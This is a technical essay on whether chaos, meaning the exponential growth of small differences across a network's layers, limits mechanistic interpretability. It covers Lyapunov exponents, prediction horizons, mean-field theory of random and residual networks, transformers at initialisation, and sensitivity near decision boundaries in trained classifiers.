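# Does chaos in deep networks set a mathematical limit on interpretability?

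## The claim and the terms it depends on

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a trained neural network. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which an automatic training procedure sets from examples. Nobody designs the network's intermediate steps, so researchers have to work them out afterwards. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a survey of the field, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) expect progress in interpretability to give people more assurance about how AI systems behave.

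Chaos theory is the mathematics of systems, such as the weather, in which tiny differences grow quickly. Every weather forecast starts from slightly wrong measurements, and the errors multiply the further ahead it looks. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) puts the limit of detailed forecasting at about ten days. As long as the measurements contain any error, a forecaster cannot get past that limit through intelligence alone.

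Each layer of a deep network transforms the output of the one before. If the layers multiply small differences the way the atmosphere does, a slightly wrong account of what a network represents at layer 10 could be badly wrong about layer 40. This may be a mathematical limit on interpretability that no better tool will remove, or it may be a problem with particular tools that other tools can avoid.

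### A network as a sequence of maps

The list of numbers that enters the network is h(0), and the list that comes out of layer ℓ is h(ℓ). The lists between input and output are the hidden states. Each layer is a fixed function from one hidden state to the next, so the layer number acts like time in a weather model. *Analysis on the Nonlinear Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) treated a deep network as a dynamical system (a state and a rule that moves it forward step by step) and argued that its nonlinearity could make it chaotic. Freedman (2023), in *ML, QML, and Dynamics*, compared plain deep networks with the "stretch and fold" maps of chaos theory. A linear step lengthens some directions and shortens others, and a nonlinear step then bends the result.

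Today's large language models are transformers, a kind of network that cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each one. Every layer computes an update and adds it to that vector. The running total is the residual stream. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, writes the rule in a form equivalent to

h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + f(h(ℓ), ℓ)

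where f has two parts: attention, through which a token's update depends on the tokens before it, and a small network that works on each token separately. After the last layer the model rescales the final vector to a standard size and converts it into a score for every possible next token.

This looks like the time-stepping formula of a physics simulation, but each layer has its own weights, so the rule changes at every step. There are also few steps, between 6 and about 100 layers by Farid's count. The definition of a step is partly a convention. A transformer layer adds to the residual stream twice, once after attention and once after the small network, so the forum version of *Transformer Dynamics* counts 64 steps in Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's open 32-layer model. The growth rate per step is then half the growth rate per layer.

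Farid separates three "clocks" on which chaos can arise in a language model: the layers of a single pass, the steps of training, and the tokens of a generated text, each of which goes back in as input. Rounding error in the arithmetic is a fourth topic. The claim about interpretability concerns the first clock, one input passing through fixed weights, and results about the others need a separate argument before they apply to it. For example, *Riddled basin geometry sets fundamental limits to predictability and reproducibility* (2025) claims a fundamental limit on predicting how a training run will turn out. The outcome there stays unpredictable even when the starting conditions are known exactly, so the mechanism is not chaos in the ordinary sense.

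### How a small difference grows

A perturbation is a small change to a network's input or to its hidden state at some layer. Suppose someone nudges h(0) by a tiny vector δ(0) and wants to know how far h(ℓ) moves. At each layer, calculus gives the answer to first order: multiply the incoming change by the layer's matrix of partial derivatives, its Jacobian. Over several layers the matrices multiply,

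δ(ℓ) ≈ J(ℓ) · … · J(2) · J(1) · δ(0)

and the product is the Jacobian of the whole stretch. It differs from input to input, because the derivatives do.

The finite-time Lyapunov exponent turns this product into a rate. Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, take the largest factor by which the product can stretch any perturbation (the largest singular value of the matrix), then its logarithm, and divide by the number of layers:

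λ = (1/ℓ) · ln(largest stretch over ℓ layers)

A perturbation in the worst direction grows if λ is positive and shrinks if it is negative. With λ = 0.2, it grows by an average of about 22% per layer.

Growth through a stack of layers can be much smaller than the growth measured in each layer would imply. For example, suppose one layer doubles the horizontal part of a perturbation and halves the vertical part, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer can stretch a perturbation by a factor of 2, but the two together leave every perturbation unchanged, so the exponent over the pair is zero. Measuring each layer separately therefore gives only an upper bound on the growth through all of them.

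The ordinary Lyapunov exponent is the growth rate of small differences in the limit as the number of steps goes to infinity. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) uses only finite-time quantities because a transformer has finitely many layers, so there is no such limit to take. Chaos in the strict sense is also a long-run property, in which a system's states stay within bounds while neighbouring states keep separating. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026), a study of a language model in a feedback loop, notes that average growth of small differences is necessary for chaos but does not establish it. A positive exponent over a few dozen layers is therefore not enough to show that a network is chaotic in the strict sense. The distinction matters less for interpretability, where growth alone is enough to cause problems.

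How one measures the size of an error matters a lot. Residual-stream vectors tend to get longer with depth. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) found that individual units in Llama 3.1 8B grow in magnitude from layer to layer. If a network only multiplied every state by 1.22 at each layer, its exponent would be about 0.2, but a 1% error would remain a 1% error. The interesting quantity is therefore the error relative to the signal. *Characterizing Well-Behaved vs. Pathological Deep Neural Networks* (Labatie, 2019) defines a similar measure, "normalised sensitivity", which tracks how far a stack of layers degrades the signal-to-noise ratio. In the calculations below, an error of 0.01 means one hundredth of the size of the state, and λ is the growth rate of that fraction.

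### What people want from an interpretation

People ask for quite different things under the name of interpretability, and amplification does not threaten them equally.

Some researchers want to read a network's hidden state. The simplest tool for this is the linear probe, a trained linear formula that estimates a property of the input, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, from the hidden state at one layer. A probe at layer 30 doesn't use any later layer, so later layers can't amplify a small error in its estimate.

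Others want to predict the effect of an intervention. A steering vector is a fixed direction added to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour in an intended way, such as making its answers more formal. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) writes the operation as h′ = h + αd, where d is the direction and α the strength. As a first guess, it estimates the change in any downstream quantity as α times that quantity's slope along d, but it offers this estimate only as motivation. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) stresses that many nonlinear transformations lie between the steered layer and the output. A slope measured at one point need not hold far from it, and amplification through those transformations can make the estimate wrong.

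The most ambitious aim is to explain an output by giving the steps that led from the input to it. Much recent work towards this aim relies on the sparse autoencoder, a trained tool that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions, ideally each with a readable meaning. *Methodological disaster zone* describes the directions as a dictionary of candidate features, with the autoencoder's internal code determining which are active and how strongly. An explanation might then run from features at layer 5 through others at layer 12 to an output token, with the inaccuracy of each step carrying into the next.

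Each of these descriptions implies a hidden state that differs slightly from the true one, and this difference is the explanation error. The error is easy to see in a sparse autoencoder, because the sum of a few directions never quite equals the original vector. It is harder to say what state a probe or an English sentence implies, so the argument below is less precise about them.

### The argument

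The case for a mathematical limit has four premises.

1. Trained networks amplify small differences exponentially with depth.
2. Every usable description of a hidden state leaves an error, and the network amplifies that error.
3. No method can prevent this.
4. What a description cannot predict, it does not explain.

Therefore the limit on interpretability is mathematical, and better tools will not remove it.

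The first premise has to be tested by measurement, and the early evidence is mixed. *Chaos in reason* (2026) reports signatures of deterministic chaos in the internal dynamics of language models. By contrast, *Transformer Dynamics* found that the residual stream in Llama 3.1 8B tended to return near its original path after a perturbation, most robustly in the lower layers. The two findings may be compatible, since a network can damp some perturbations and amplify others, but a premise about trained networks in general needs evidence from more than one network. The premise also requires perturbations to grow *exponentially*, which is a stronger condition than growth alone.

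The second premise is reasonably well supported as a claim about present tools. In an informal forum post, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq estimates that inserting a leading sparse autoencoder at one layer typically reduces a language model's next-token prediction to the level of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. The estimate is extrapolated from scaling curves, so the exact fractions are somewhat uncertain.

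As a statement about every possible description, though, the premise depends entirely on what "usable" means. Weather forecasters have an error because nobody can measure the whole atmosphere. But as Farid observes, one can run a trained transformer millions of times, observe it completely and differentiate it exactly. The full list of weights and activations has no explanation error and predicts the output perfectly, because it is the model, but it is useless to a human reader. The explanation error in the argument therefore comes from wanting a description much shorter than the model. Proving the premise requires specifying how short a description must be to count as usable, and no result from chaos theory supplies that number.

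The third premise holds only if it means that no method can carry one fixed approximate description forward through arbitrarily many layers. The rate at which errors grow is a property of the network, so changing the interpretability method will not alter it. But a method can start with a smaller error, or observe the true state again a few layers later and restart from there, as weather services do every day with new observations. It can also predict something less detailed than the full state. AI Impacts points out that, in chaotic systems generally, statistics of the motion may remain predictable after the motion itself has become unpredictable.

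The fourth premise is philosophical and ties explanation to prediction much more tightly than everyday usage does, since people explain storms they could not have forecast. Without it, the first three premises establish a limit on forecasting hidden states, but not on understanding them.

### The prediction horizon

Suppose a description has error e at some layer, and that the network multiplies the error by exp(λ) at each layer after it. After ℓ layers the error is e·exp(λℓ). Choose a tolerance D, the largest error at which the description is still any use. The error reaches the tolerance when

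e · exp(λℓ) = D

Dividing by e and taking logarithms gives the prediction horizon,

ℓ* = ln(D/e) / λ

which is the number of layers after which the description has failed by its own standard.

If a description is accurate to 1% (e = 0.01), λ = 0.2, and D = 1, the point at which the error is as large as the state, then the horizon is ln(100)/0.2, or about 23 layers. Making the description ten times more accurate, to 0.1%, moves the horizon to about 34.5 layers, and each further tenfold improvement adds another 11.5. The argument is attractive because tools improve by multiples, and each tenfold improvement extends the horizon by only this fixed number of layers.

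D = 1 is also generous, because a description is useless once its error is as large as the state. With D = 0.1, which is closer to what an engineer would accept, the 1% description lasts 11.5 layers.

But the horizon depends as strongly on the growth rate λ as on anything the interpreter does. The table shows the horizon calculated from the formula for four values of λ, with D = 1.

| Growth rate λ per layer | Horizon at 1% error | Horizon at 0.1% error | Error needed to last 80 layers |
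|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 92 layers | 138 layers | 0.018 |
| 0.1 | 46 layers | 69 layers | 0.00034 |
| 0.2 | 23 layers | 35 layers | 0.00000011 |
| 0.5 | 9 layers | 14 layers | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

At λ = 0.05, a description with 1% error stays useful through all 80 layers of a model, so there is no barrier. At λ = 0.5, the description would need to be more accurate than ordinary 64-bit arithmetic allows. The whole dispute is about values of λ within this narrow range.

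In the middle case, an 80-layer model needs e near 1e-7, which is roughly 90,000 times better than 1% and about the relative precision of a 32-bit floating-point number. This is very demanding but finite, so chaos alone does not establish a mathematical limit. Exponential growth implies that, for any fixed error above zero, the description fails at some depth. But a real model has a fixed depth, and for any fixed depth, some nonzero error is small enough for the description to survive. A theorem about networks of unlimited depth fixes the error first and then chooses the depth, which is the wrong order for someone studying a particular 80-layer model.

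Some of the formula's simplifications make the horizon too long, and others make it too short. The formula assumes a single error at the start, which then grows. A description that replaces the true state with its own approximation at every layer makes a new error each time. If all those errors line up in the worst direction, their sum after ℓ layers is e·(exp(λℓ) − 1)/(exp(λ) − 1), and with the numbers above the horizon drops from 23 layers to about 16. Bushnaq worries about this in practice, because anyone who studies circuits of sparse-autoencoder features has to insert autoencoders at several layers at once, and the damage may add up.

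On the other hand, λ is the growth rate in the worst direction, and an error may not point that way. The growth may also not be exponential. Labatie derived exponential growth of sensitivity for some plain feedforward networks at initialisation, but only power-law growth for residual networks with batch normalisation (a rescaling step common in image models). Transformers share the residual design but use a different normalisation, so the result does not apply to them directly. Still, the form of growth matters. If error grew in proportion to depth, as e·ℓ, a description with 1% error would last 100 layers and one with 0.1% error would last 1,000. A tenfold improvement in accuracy would extend a description's range tenfold, so there would be no reason to call the limit a wall.

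In steering, the growth that makes predictions inaccurate also amplifies the intended effect. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), steering works at all because a small initial deviation can build up as it passes through the layers. Suppose a steering vector is 90% the intended direction and 10% something else. If both parts grow at the same rate, their proportions at layer 80 are the same as at the start, so amplification alone has done no harm. For steering to fail in the way the argument describes, either the unwanted part must lie in faster-growing directions than the wanted part, or both must grow so large that the first-order estimate no longer holds. Either could happen, but a positive exponent alone doesn't imply that either will.

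### Where the claim comes from

No known paper or essay makes the whole argument, and none seems to both say that steering becomes unpredictable after about ln(1/e) layers and call that a mathematical constraint. The four premises and their connection to the horizon formula are a reconstruction. The argument's parts have been published, mostly in works written for other purposes.

Theoretical work on deep networks first treated exponential separation as an advantage. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) studied random networks, which can pass from an ordered phase, where nearby inputs converge, to a chaotic one, where they separate. It presented the chaotic phase as a source of expressive power, since it lets a deep network compute exponentially complicated functions of simple inputs. *Neural ODE Transformers* (2025) uses Lyapunov exponents to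 identify which tokens a model is sensitive to, and counts this as a gain in interpretability.

Papers began to describe chaos as an obstacle to interpretability in about 2020. *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, lists chaotic behaviour in even simple networks among the reasons why interpretability is hard. *Scope and Sense of XAI* (Leventi-Peetz, 2021) argues that studying explainability methods and their flaws requires approaches from chaos theory. Neither claims that interpretability is impossible. The textbook *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) comes closer, saying that it does not expect strongly chaotic networks to be "effectively describable or practically trainable". But that passage uses chaos in a different sense, to mean large fluctuations from one random draw of a network to the next. The remark is also much less relevant to the models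 people use, since those models are not strongly chaotic if such networks can't be trained.

AI Impacts explicitly describes a limit that no intelligence can overcome, and applies the idea to weather, pinball and human brains. Its page includes qualifications that carry over well to networks: it is hard to prove that a system with many variables is chaotic, engineers can sometimes design the chaos out, and it is sometimes possible to control which chaotic pattern occurs. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) attacks mechanistic interpretability as a field and attributes its disappointments to a flawed foundational assumption.

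Two preprints from 2026 come closest to the steering claim and to the formula. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) nudges the hidden state at a given layer in ten random directions, each time by 1% of its length, and measures how far the model's output scores move per unit of nudge. It states in a single sentence that a high value means steering vectors will have unpredictable effects at that layer, which is the first half of the argument, applied to steering. The paper gives no growth law and treats sensitivity as secondary to its main predictor of steering success, how linearly accessible a concept is at the layer.

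The logarithm also appears in *Between Amnesia and Chaos* (Munigety, 2026), which simulates networks of masses and springs, with 20 oscillators, and uses an optimiser to tune their physical properties for a memory task. Munigety derives a memory horizon of (2/γ)·ln(1/ε), where γ is the damping and ε is the smallest usable fraction of the training signal. This has exactly the same form as ℓ*, but it describes decay instead of growth, with the signal shrinking until it is too faint to use. The paper has a separate condition for growth, in which the tolerable Lyapunov exponent shrinks as the run gets longer. It also contains the closest published statement to premise 4. Munigety measured positive exponents over much of the range of damping, and concludes that the trained network's answers are "no more legible" than the behaviour of other chaotic systems. This conclusion is an inference from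 chaos and not an experimental finding, because the experiments measure exponents and recall accuracy, neither of which tests an interpretation. Munigety also accepts that much can still be inspected, since one can name every variable, monitor the energy and plot the motion.

### Three meanings of "fundamental"

People who say that interpretability faces a fundamental limit and people who deny it may not be contradicting each other, because that statement can mean at least three different things.

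The strongest version of the claim is that no method can do the task. A proof would need a lower bound on the error of every usable description, a growth rate that stays positive for the errors in question, and a model deeper than the resulting horizon. The lower bound is the hard part, because an exact copy of the model has no error. Any such proof must therefore define "usable", for instance by setting a maximum length, in a way that excludes the model's own weights without assuming the conclusion.

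A weaker claim is that the task is impossible for one class of methods. Results of this type exist, though not about chaos. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) calls steering vectors "fundamentally non-identifiable" given access to a single layer, because many different vectors produce indistinguishable behaviour. The paper recommends structural constraints beyond behavioural testing, so even a limit it calls fundamental may be avoidable with methods outside the class. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) follows this pattern on a related problem. It criticises existing approaches for lacking a theorem that the circuits they find belong to the model and not to the search procedure, then changes the basic mathematical object to get one.

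The third claim is that the task is possible but takes resources that grow exponentially with depth. The horizon formula fits this claim most naturally, but supporting it also requires knowing how resources grow with accuracy. For an approximation to last through L layers, its initial error e can be at most about D·exp(−λL). With D = 1 and λ = 0.2, doubling the depth from 80 to 160 layers squares the required error, from about 1e-7 to about 1e-14. If greater accuracy only takes more digits, the number of digits grows linearly with depth, by about 0.29 bits per number for each layer, or 23 bits for 80 layers. If it takes a larger dictionary of features, the number of features could be enormous. Suppose, for illustration, that halving a sparse autoencoder's error takes twice as many features. Going from 1% error to the 80-layer requirement would then take a dictionary about 90,000 times larger,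 which no person could read in full.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, calls incomplete explanations and poor scaling "open challenges but not fundamental barriers". Under the first meaning of the word, that is very likely right for now, since nobody has proved the theorem. Under the third, it is much less clear, because sufficiently poor scaling is itself a barrier. The review was not discussing chaos, and the growth rate that would determine how bad the scaling gets has to be measured in actual networks.

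## Chaos in untrained networks

The proofs of exponential growth across layers apply to networks at initialisation, before training has changed their random weights. This randomness makes the mathematics manageable. In a very wide layer, each unit sums many random terms, so averages over the layer barely change from one random draw of the weights to the next. A few equations for those averages can then describe the layer without tracking each weight. Physicists call this a mean-field theory.

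### The growth rate of a random network

Poole and colleagues carried out the basic calculation in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*. They studied a network without residual connections. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's output by a matrix of weights, adds a constant (the bias) to each unit, and passes every result through an activation function φ, commonly tanh, which squashes large numbers towards 1 or −1. The weights have mean zero and variance σ_w²/N, where N is the width of the layer, and the biases have variance σ_b². For a given activation function, the rest of the calculation depends only on σ_w² and σ_b².

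The calculation starts with the size of the signal. Let q(ℓ) be the mean squared input to the units of layer ℓ. Then

q(ℓ) = σ_w² · E[φ(√q(ℓ−1) · z)²] + σ_b²

where z is a standard normal random number and E is the average over it. This is the length map. In a tanh network, repeating it brings q to a fixed value q*, often within four layers and whatever the size of the input. From then on, two inputs can differ only in direction.

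The correlation map describes the difference in direction. Let c be the cosine of the angle between the two hidden states, so that c = 1 means they point the same way. The map gives c at each layer from c at the layer before. Identical inputs stay identical, so c = 1 is always a fixed point, but what happens to *nearly* identical inputs depends on the slope of the map there:

χ₁ = σ_w² · E[φ′(√q* · z)²]

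Here φ′ is the derivative of the activation function. Each layer multiplies a small gap between c and 1 by about χ₁, so the gap closes if χ₁ is below 1 (the ordered phase) and widens if χ₁ is above 1 (the chaotic phase). Larger weights raise χ₁, while saturation lowers it because the derivative of tanh is close to zero for large inputs.

Poole and colleagues also show that χ₁ is the average factor by which one layer multiplies the *squared* length of a small random perturbation. The growth rate of the length itself is therefore

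λ = ½ ln χ₁

With χ₁ = 1.2, λ is about 0.09, and a perturbation grows by a factor of about 95 over 50 layers. A 1% error in a description of the state would therefore become about as large as the state itself after about 50 layers. With χ₁ = 0.8, the same perturbation would shrink to about 1/265 of its starting size over 50 layers.

This λ describes a perturbation in a random direction, whereas the finite-time exponent defined earlier uses the worst direction. A large square random matrix that preserves squared length on average still doubles the length of the vector it stretches most. So a network with χ₁ = 1 can have a positive worst-case exponent in every layer.

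Growth in the chaotic phase also stops. The cosine c settles at a value c* below 1, typically after about 20 layers, and with very large weights the two states end up at right angles. This final value does not depend on how close the inputs were at the start. In *Revisiting Deep Information Propagation* (2025), D'Inverno, Hu and colleagues compare pairs of unrelated inputs with pairs that differ by one part in 100,000. After 10 layers, the two kinds of pair are easy to tell apart by the distance between their hidden states, but after 1,000 layers they are not.

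Clark (2026), in *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks*, derives all the Lyapunov exponents of a large random recurrent network, which applies the same weights at every time step. In the network's chaotic phase, the number of growing directions is proportional to the number of neurons. This makes it less likely that chaos in deep networks affects only a few directions that an interpreter could treat separately, although the result does not transfer directly to feedforward networks, which have new weights at each layer.

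### Why training starts near the boundary

Training computes a gradient, which gives the direction to change each weight. The computation runs backwards from the output and multiplies by the same layer Jacobians (transposed) that carry a perturbation forwards. Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) showed in *Deep Information Propagation* that gradients vanish in the ordered phase, so the early layers hardly learn, and explode in the chaotic phase. They also found that a random network is trainable when information can travel all the way through it. The depth that information can reach becomes infinite at the boundary between the phases, χ₁ = 1, often called the edge of chaos. Very deep plain networks can therefore train only if they start close to this boundary.

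This casts doubt on the first premise of the argument, that trained networks amplify small differences exponentially. Suppose that training can tolerate gradients that grow up to a hundredfold between the last layer and the first. For a plain random network of L layers, exp(λL) must then be at most 100. The same condition keeps a 1% error at the input from growing beyond 100% over the L layers. The figure of 100 is only illustrative, and a good optimiser may tolerate more, but in a random network, trainability and a long prediction horizon are nearly the same property. Engineers avoid the strongly chaotic networks, for which exponential growth is best established.

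The edge of chaos does not fully determine trainability, though. *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains* (2025) points out that a network can lose information as the strength of each signal settles to a steady value, even when the correlation between two inputs survives. It places the onset of trainability along a different line in the plane of weight and bias variances, which meets the edge of chaos only at σ_w² = 1 with zero bias. Schoenholz and colleagues report that dropout, which switches off random units during training, removes the critical point. *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* (2023) cites studies in which starting at the edge was not enough for good performance on new data.

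We also can't infer much about a trained network from a good initialization. In *Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks*, Bukva and de Gier (2023) ask why a network should stay near its initial regime as its weights change. The theory of random networks does not answer this, so it can't show that a trained model is either near-critical or chaotic.

### Residual connections dilute the growth

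Plain networks are in any case a poor model of today's systems, because residual connections change the form of the growth.

Suppose that each layer adds a roughly equal, independent contribution. After ℓ layers the squared length of the state is proportional to ℓ, and the newest contribution makes up only about 1/ℓ of it. That contribution may carry a larger relative error than the state it came from, but the rest of the state dilutes it. Layer ℓ therefore multiplies the relative error by about

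1 + a/ℓ

where a depends on how strongly a single layer amplifies. The product of these factors grows like ℓ to the power a. With a = 1 it is easy to calculate exactly, because the factors are 2/1, 3/2, 4/3 and so on up to 81/80, and everything cancels except 81. An error at the start of an 80-layer network grows 81 times. Exponential growth at 0.1 per layer would multiply it by about 3,000.

The power law produces less error growth than the exponential only in deep networks. Over 20 layers, the power law multiplies the error by 21 and the exponential by about 7, and the two do not cross until about layer 36. Under the power law, growth also depends heavily on where the error enters. An error that enters just after layer 20 grows only 81/21, or about 3.9 times, by layer 80, because the state is already large when the error enters. Under the exponential law, it would grow about 400 times over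 those 60 layers. This difference may matter more than the total over the full depth to someone who inserts an approximation in the middle of a model.

Published theory supports the dilution argument. Labatie proved that the relative growth factor of each residual unit lies between two expressions of the form (1 + η/(ℓ+1))^½, for constants η, provided that the signal variances and the amplification inside each unit stay within fixed bounds. For large ℓ, each expression is approximately 1 + a/ℓ, with a = η/2. Growth *within* a residual unit is still exponential in the number of layers it contains, so η can be large, which makes the power-law growth across units steep. Batch normalisation guarantees the bounds in his ReLU networks, but without residual connections it does not prevent exponential growth.

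Yang and Schoenholz (2017), in *Mean Field Residual Networks*, studied residual networks without normalisation. For tanh and several related activation functions, the angle between two inputs approached its final value at a polynomial rate, whereas in plain tanh networks it does so exponentially. Gradients in tanh residual networks grew as the exponential of the square root of depth, which is slower than any exponential in depth but faster than any power of depth.

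They found one case of fully exponential gradient growth, in residual networks with an extra weight matrix in each layer and the ReLU activation, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. This exception is less serious for interpretability than it looks, because without normalisation the state grows exponentially too. ReLU's output scales in proportion to its input, so each layer's contribution is proportional to the state. In the mean-field equations without biases, each layer multiplies the squared length of the state and of a random perturbation by the same factor, so the relative error does not grow.

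### Transformers at initialisation

Most current transformers use pre-LayerNorm, which rescales a copy of the residual stream before each attention step and each small-network step and leaves the stream itself unchanged. Alekseev (2026), in *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers*, derives that random perturbations in such a network grow as a power of depth for any initial weight variances.

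His equations show why the perturbation grows as a power of depth. In a simplified version, attention leaves the average squared perturbation unchanged, while each small network multiplies it by 1 + s/q, where q is the mean squared size of the state and s is a constant set by the weights. Since q grows in proportion to depth, this factor again has the form 1 + a/ℓ. But the small network also adds s to q, which multiplies q by the same factor, and attention increases q further. A random perturbation in this model therefore does not grow relative to the state.

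That conclusion depends on ReLU and on perturbations that differ randomly from token to token, which attention averages away in a long text. A steering vector added at every token survives the averaging, so it can grow relative to the state, although each layer's contribution is still diluted. Alekseev also assumes wide layers, attention spread evenly over all tokens, and token vectors that all have the same length and the same angle to one another. He tested the theory on an untrained image transformer with 128 blocks. In the middle and deep blocks, the predictions were typically within a factor of 1.25 of the measurements.

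The growth also depends on normalisation. Some recent designs replace LayerNorm with a tanh-like function applied to each number separately. In Alekseev's equations, this makes the growth factor fall off with the square root of depth instead of depth itself, and the growth becomes a stretched exponential, as in the tanh residual networks.

Cowsik, Nebabu and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Dynamics of Signal Propagation Predict Trainability of Transformers*, find an order-chaos transition with true exponents in random transformers, which seems to contradict all this. In the ordered phase the token vectors collapse onto a line, and in the chaotic phase they repel one another until every pair is at the same angle. The difference may lie in the residual connection. Their formula multiplies the old state by an adjustable factor before adding the new contribution. If that factor is below 1, old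 contributions fade, the state settles at a constant size, and new contributions are never diluted, so exponential behaviour returns. With a factor of exactly 1, as in a standard transformer, the state keeps growing and the dilution argument applies.

Cowsik and colleagues derive one exponent for angles and another for gradients, and find that test loss after training was lowest when both were zero. Random transformers can also fail in the opposite way to chaos, when all tokens become alike. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) finds that this collapse comes much later with pre-LayerNorm than when normalisation follows each step.

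In two small untrained Pythia language models, Farid directly measured the relative exponent for each layer's worst direction. It fell with depth, from 1.20 to 0.53 in one model and from 1.19 to 0.39 in the other, as dilution predicts. The values are large, but each is the maximum for a single layer, so together they give only an upper bound on growth through the whole stack.

### Finite width and the choice of activation function

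Mean-field theory predicts a smooth boundary between order and chaos, but real networks have a finite number of units. D'Inverno and colleagues mapped the boundary for plain networks 100 units wide and 1,000 layers deep, and found a fractal, with finer structure at every magnification they tried. They estimated its dimension at about 1.85. A smooth curve has dimension 1, and a filled area has dimension 2. For convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, they estimated about 1.8.

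The fractal lies in the plane of initial weight and bias variances, so a tiny change in those settings can move a network from one phase to the other. This is different from sensitivity to a tiny change in a hidden state. The networks were also ten times deeper than they were wide, while large language models are far wider than they are deep. According to Labatie, the mean-field approximation holds when depth is small compared with width, so it should suit the shape of an untrained language model much better. D'Inverno and colleagues leave residual connections, layer normalisation and transformers to future work.

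The activation function also affects which phase a network is in. Lesser and Chowdhury (2026), in *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks*, randomly assigned each unit of a plain network either tanh or Swish, a smooth relative of ReLU. Their theory predicts a transition when about 91% of the units use Swish, for inputs of very small variance. In simulations with larger inputs, networks went from damping perturbations to amplifying them as the share of Swish units rose, and the Lyapunov exponent crossed zero at about 83%. A designer can therefore adjust how chaotic a network is, at least before training.

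They then trained small networks on two image-recognition tasks and got the best results from mixtures near the transition. But these networks had only two hidden layers, and Lesser and Chowdhury note that shallow networks gain little from being near criticality. An exponent can have almost no effect over two layers, so the mixture may have helped for some other reason.

### What training does to the assumptions

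Infinite width, one of the three main assumptions, is false even before training, but it causes fairly little error in a wide random network. The problem is more serious after training, because the equations assume that every unit in a layer behaves like a draw from the same bell curve, and a trained layer can instead rely on a few units with very large values. Alekseev's theory also assumes that a model spreads its attention evenly, which a trained model may not do.

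Training also makes the weights non-random. Mean-field results describe a typical draw from a distribution, whereas training produces atypical weights that perform a task. These weights may suppress differences that are irrelevant to the task and amplify ones that matter, such as the word "not" in a question. An average over random directions would miss both effects.

The loss of independence between layers probably matters most for the growth law. Yang and Schoenholz even calculate gradients as if they traveled back through a fresh set of random weights. They acknowledge that their independence assumptions are not strictly true, though the predictions worked well in practice. Training makes later layers use the outputs of earlier ones. Growth through the stack can approach the product of the layers' separate maxima if successive layers stretch the same directions, but it can be far smaller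 if later layers correct earlier ones. The layers' contributions also need not stay equal, and a very large update from a late layer would undo much of the dilution.

Poole and colleagues propose the random network as a "null model", a baseline for identifying what is special about trained networks. In a standard residual transformer with random weights, a small difference between inputs grows at most as a power of depth, so exponential growth in a trained model would have to come from training.

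## How far trained networks amplify small changes

Researchers have tested whether small changes grow exponentially in trained networks ranging from toy classifiers to language models with 32 billion parameters. Their results seem to conflict, mostly because the experiments shifted hidden states in different directions and by very different amounts.

### Sensitivity near decision boundaries

Storm and colleagues trained plain tanh networks to classify points by whether they lay inside or outside a circle. Across the plane, they calculated the finite-time exponent for a tiny change to the input in the direction the network amplifies most. In narrow, deep networks, the large positive exponents formed a ridge along the circle. The same pattern appeared in a 16-layer network that recognised handwritten digits with 98.88% accuracy. Its exponents were very small or negative at the centre of each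 cluster of similar digits, and much larger between clusters. The network also made more mistakes on images with larger exponents.

In these networks, how much a small change is amplified depends on the input. A classifier has to give different answers to similar inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary, and it can only do so by amplifying the small difference between them. It doesn't need to amplify the difference between two clear examples of the digit 3, because both should get the same answer.

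On the ridge, the exponent multiplied by the number of layers levelled off as the networks got deeper, so adding layers did not keep adding amplification either. Storm and colleagues explain that the network learns to turn the typical spacing between neighbouring training points into an output difference of about 1, which requires the same total stretch regardless of the number of layers. Suppose the spacing is 0.01, so the network must stretch it by a factor of 100. The exponent is then 0.46 with 10 layers and 0.046 with 100 layers. A perturbation of 0.01 at the input grows to about 1 at the output in both networks, so the deeper one is no harder to predict. The argument for a barrier depends on the exponent staying the same as models get deeper, but here it fell in inverse proportion to depth.

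Training also moved the exponents towards zero. In networks with eight hidden layers of 50 units, Storm and colleagues started from weights that gave mostly negative, roughly zero or mostly positive exponents, and in all three cases the distribution was centred around zero after training. The ridges faded as the networks got wider, and in the limit of infinite width the exponent is the same for every input. Language models are thousands of units wide, so they may not have such ridges.

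Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026), in *Dynamics to decision*, worked out when such ridges must appear. They considered two classes of inputs that follow bell curves of equal width, for which one can write down the best possible classifier exactly. If r is the distance from the boundary and α measures how well separated the classes are, the sensitivity of the predicted probability is

(α/4) · sech²(αr/2)

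which peaks at the boundary and falls off on both sides. The network calculates this probability from a raw score, the logit, and the sensitivity of the logit depends on the training objective. With squared error, it peaks at the boundary too. With cross-entropy, the standard objective for language models, it equals α everywhere, and the ridge in the probability comes entirely from the last step, which squashes the score into a number between 0 and 1. Storm and colleagues trained their toy networks with squared error, which is another reason for caution about carrying the ridges over to language models.

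With three classes, sensitivity can have a local minimum at a decision boundary. In the symmetric case that Panahi and colleagues solved, this happens on the part of the boundary between two classes where the third class has a probability above about 24%.

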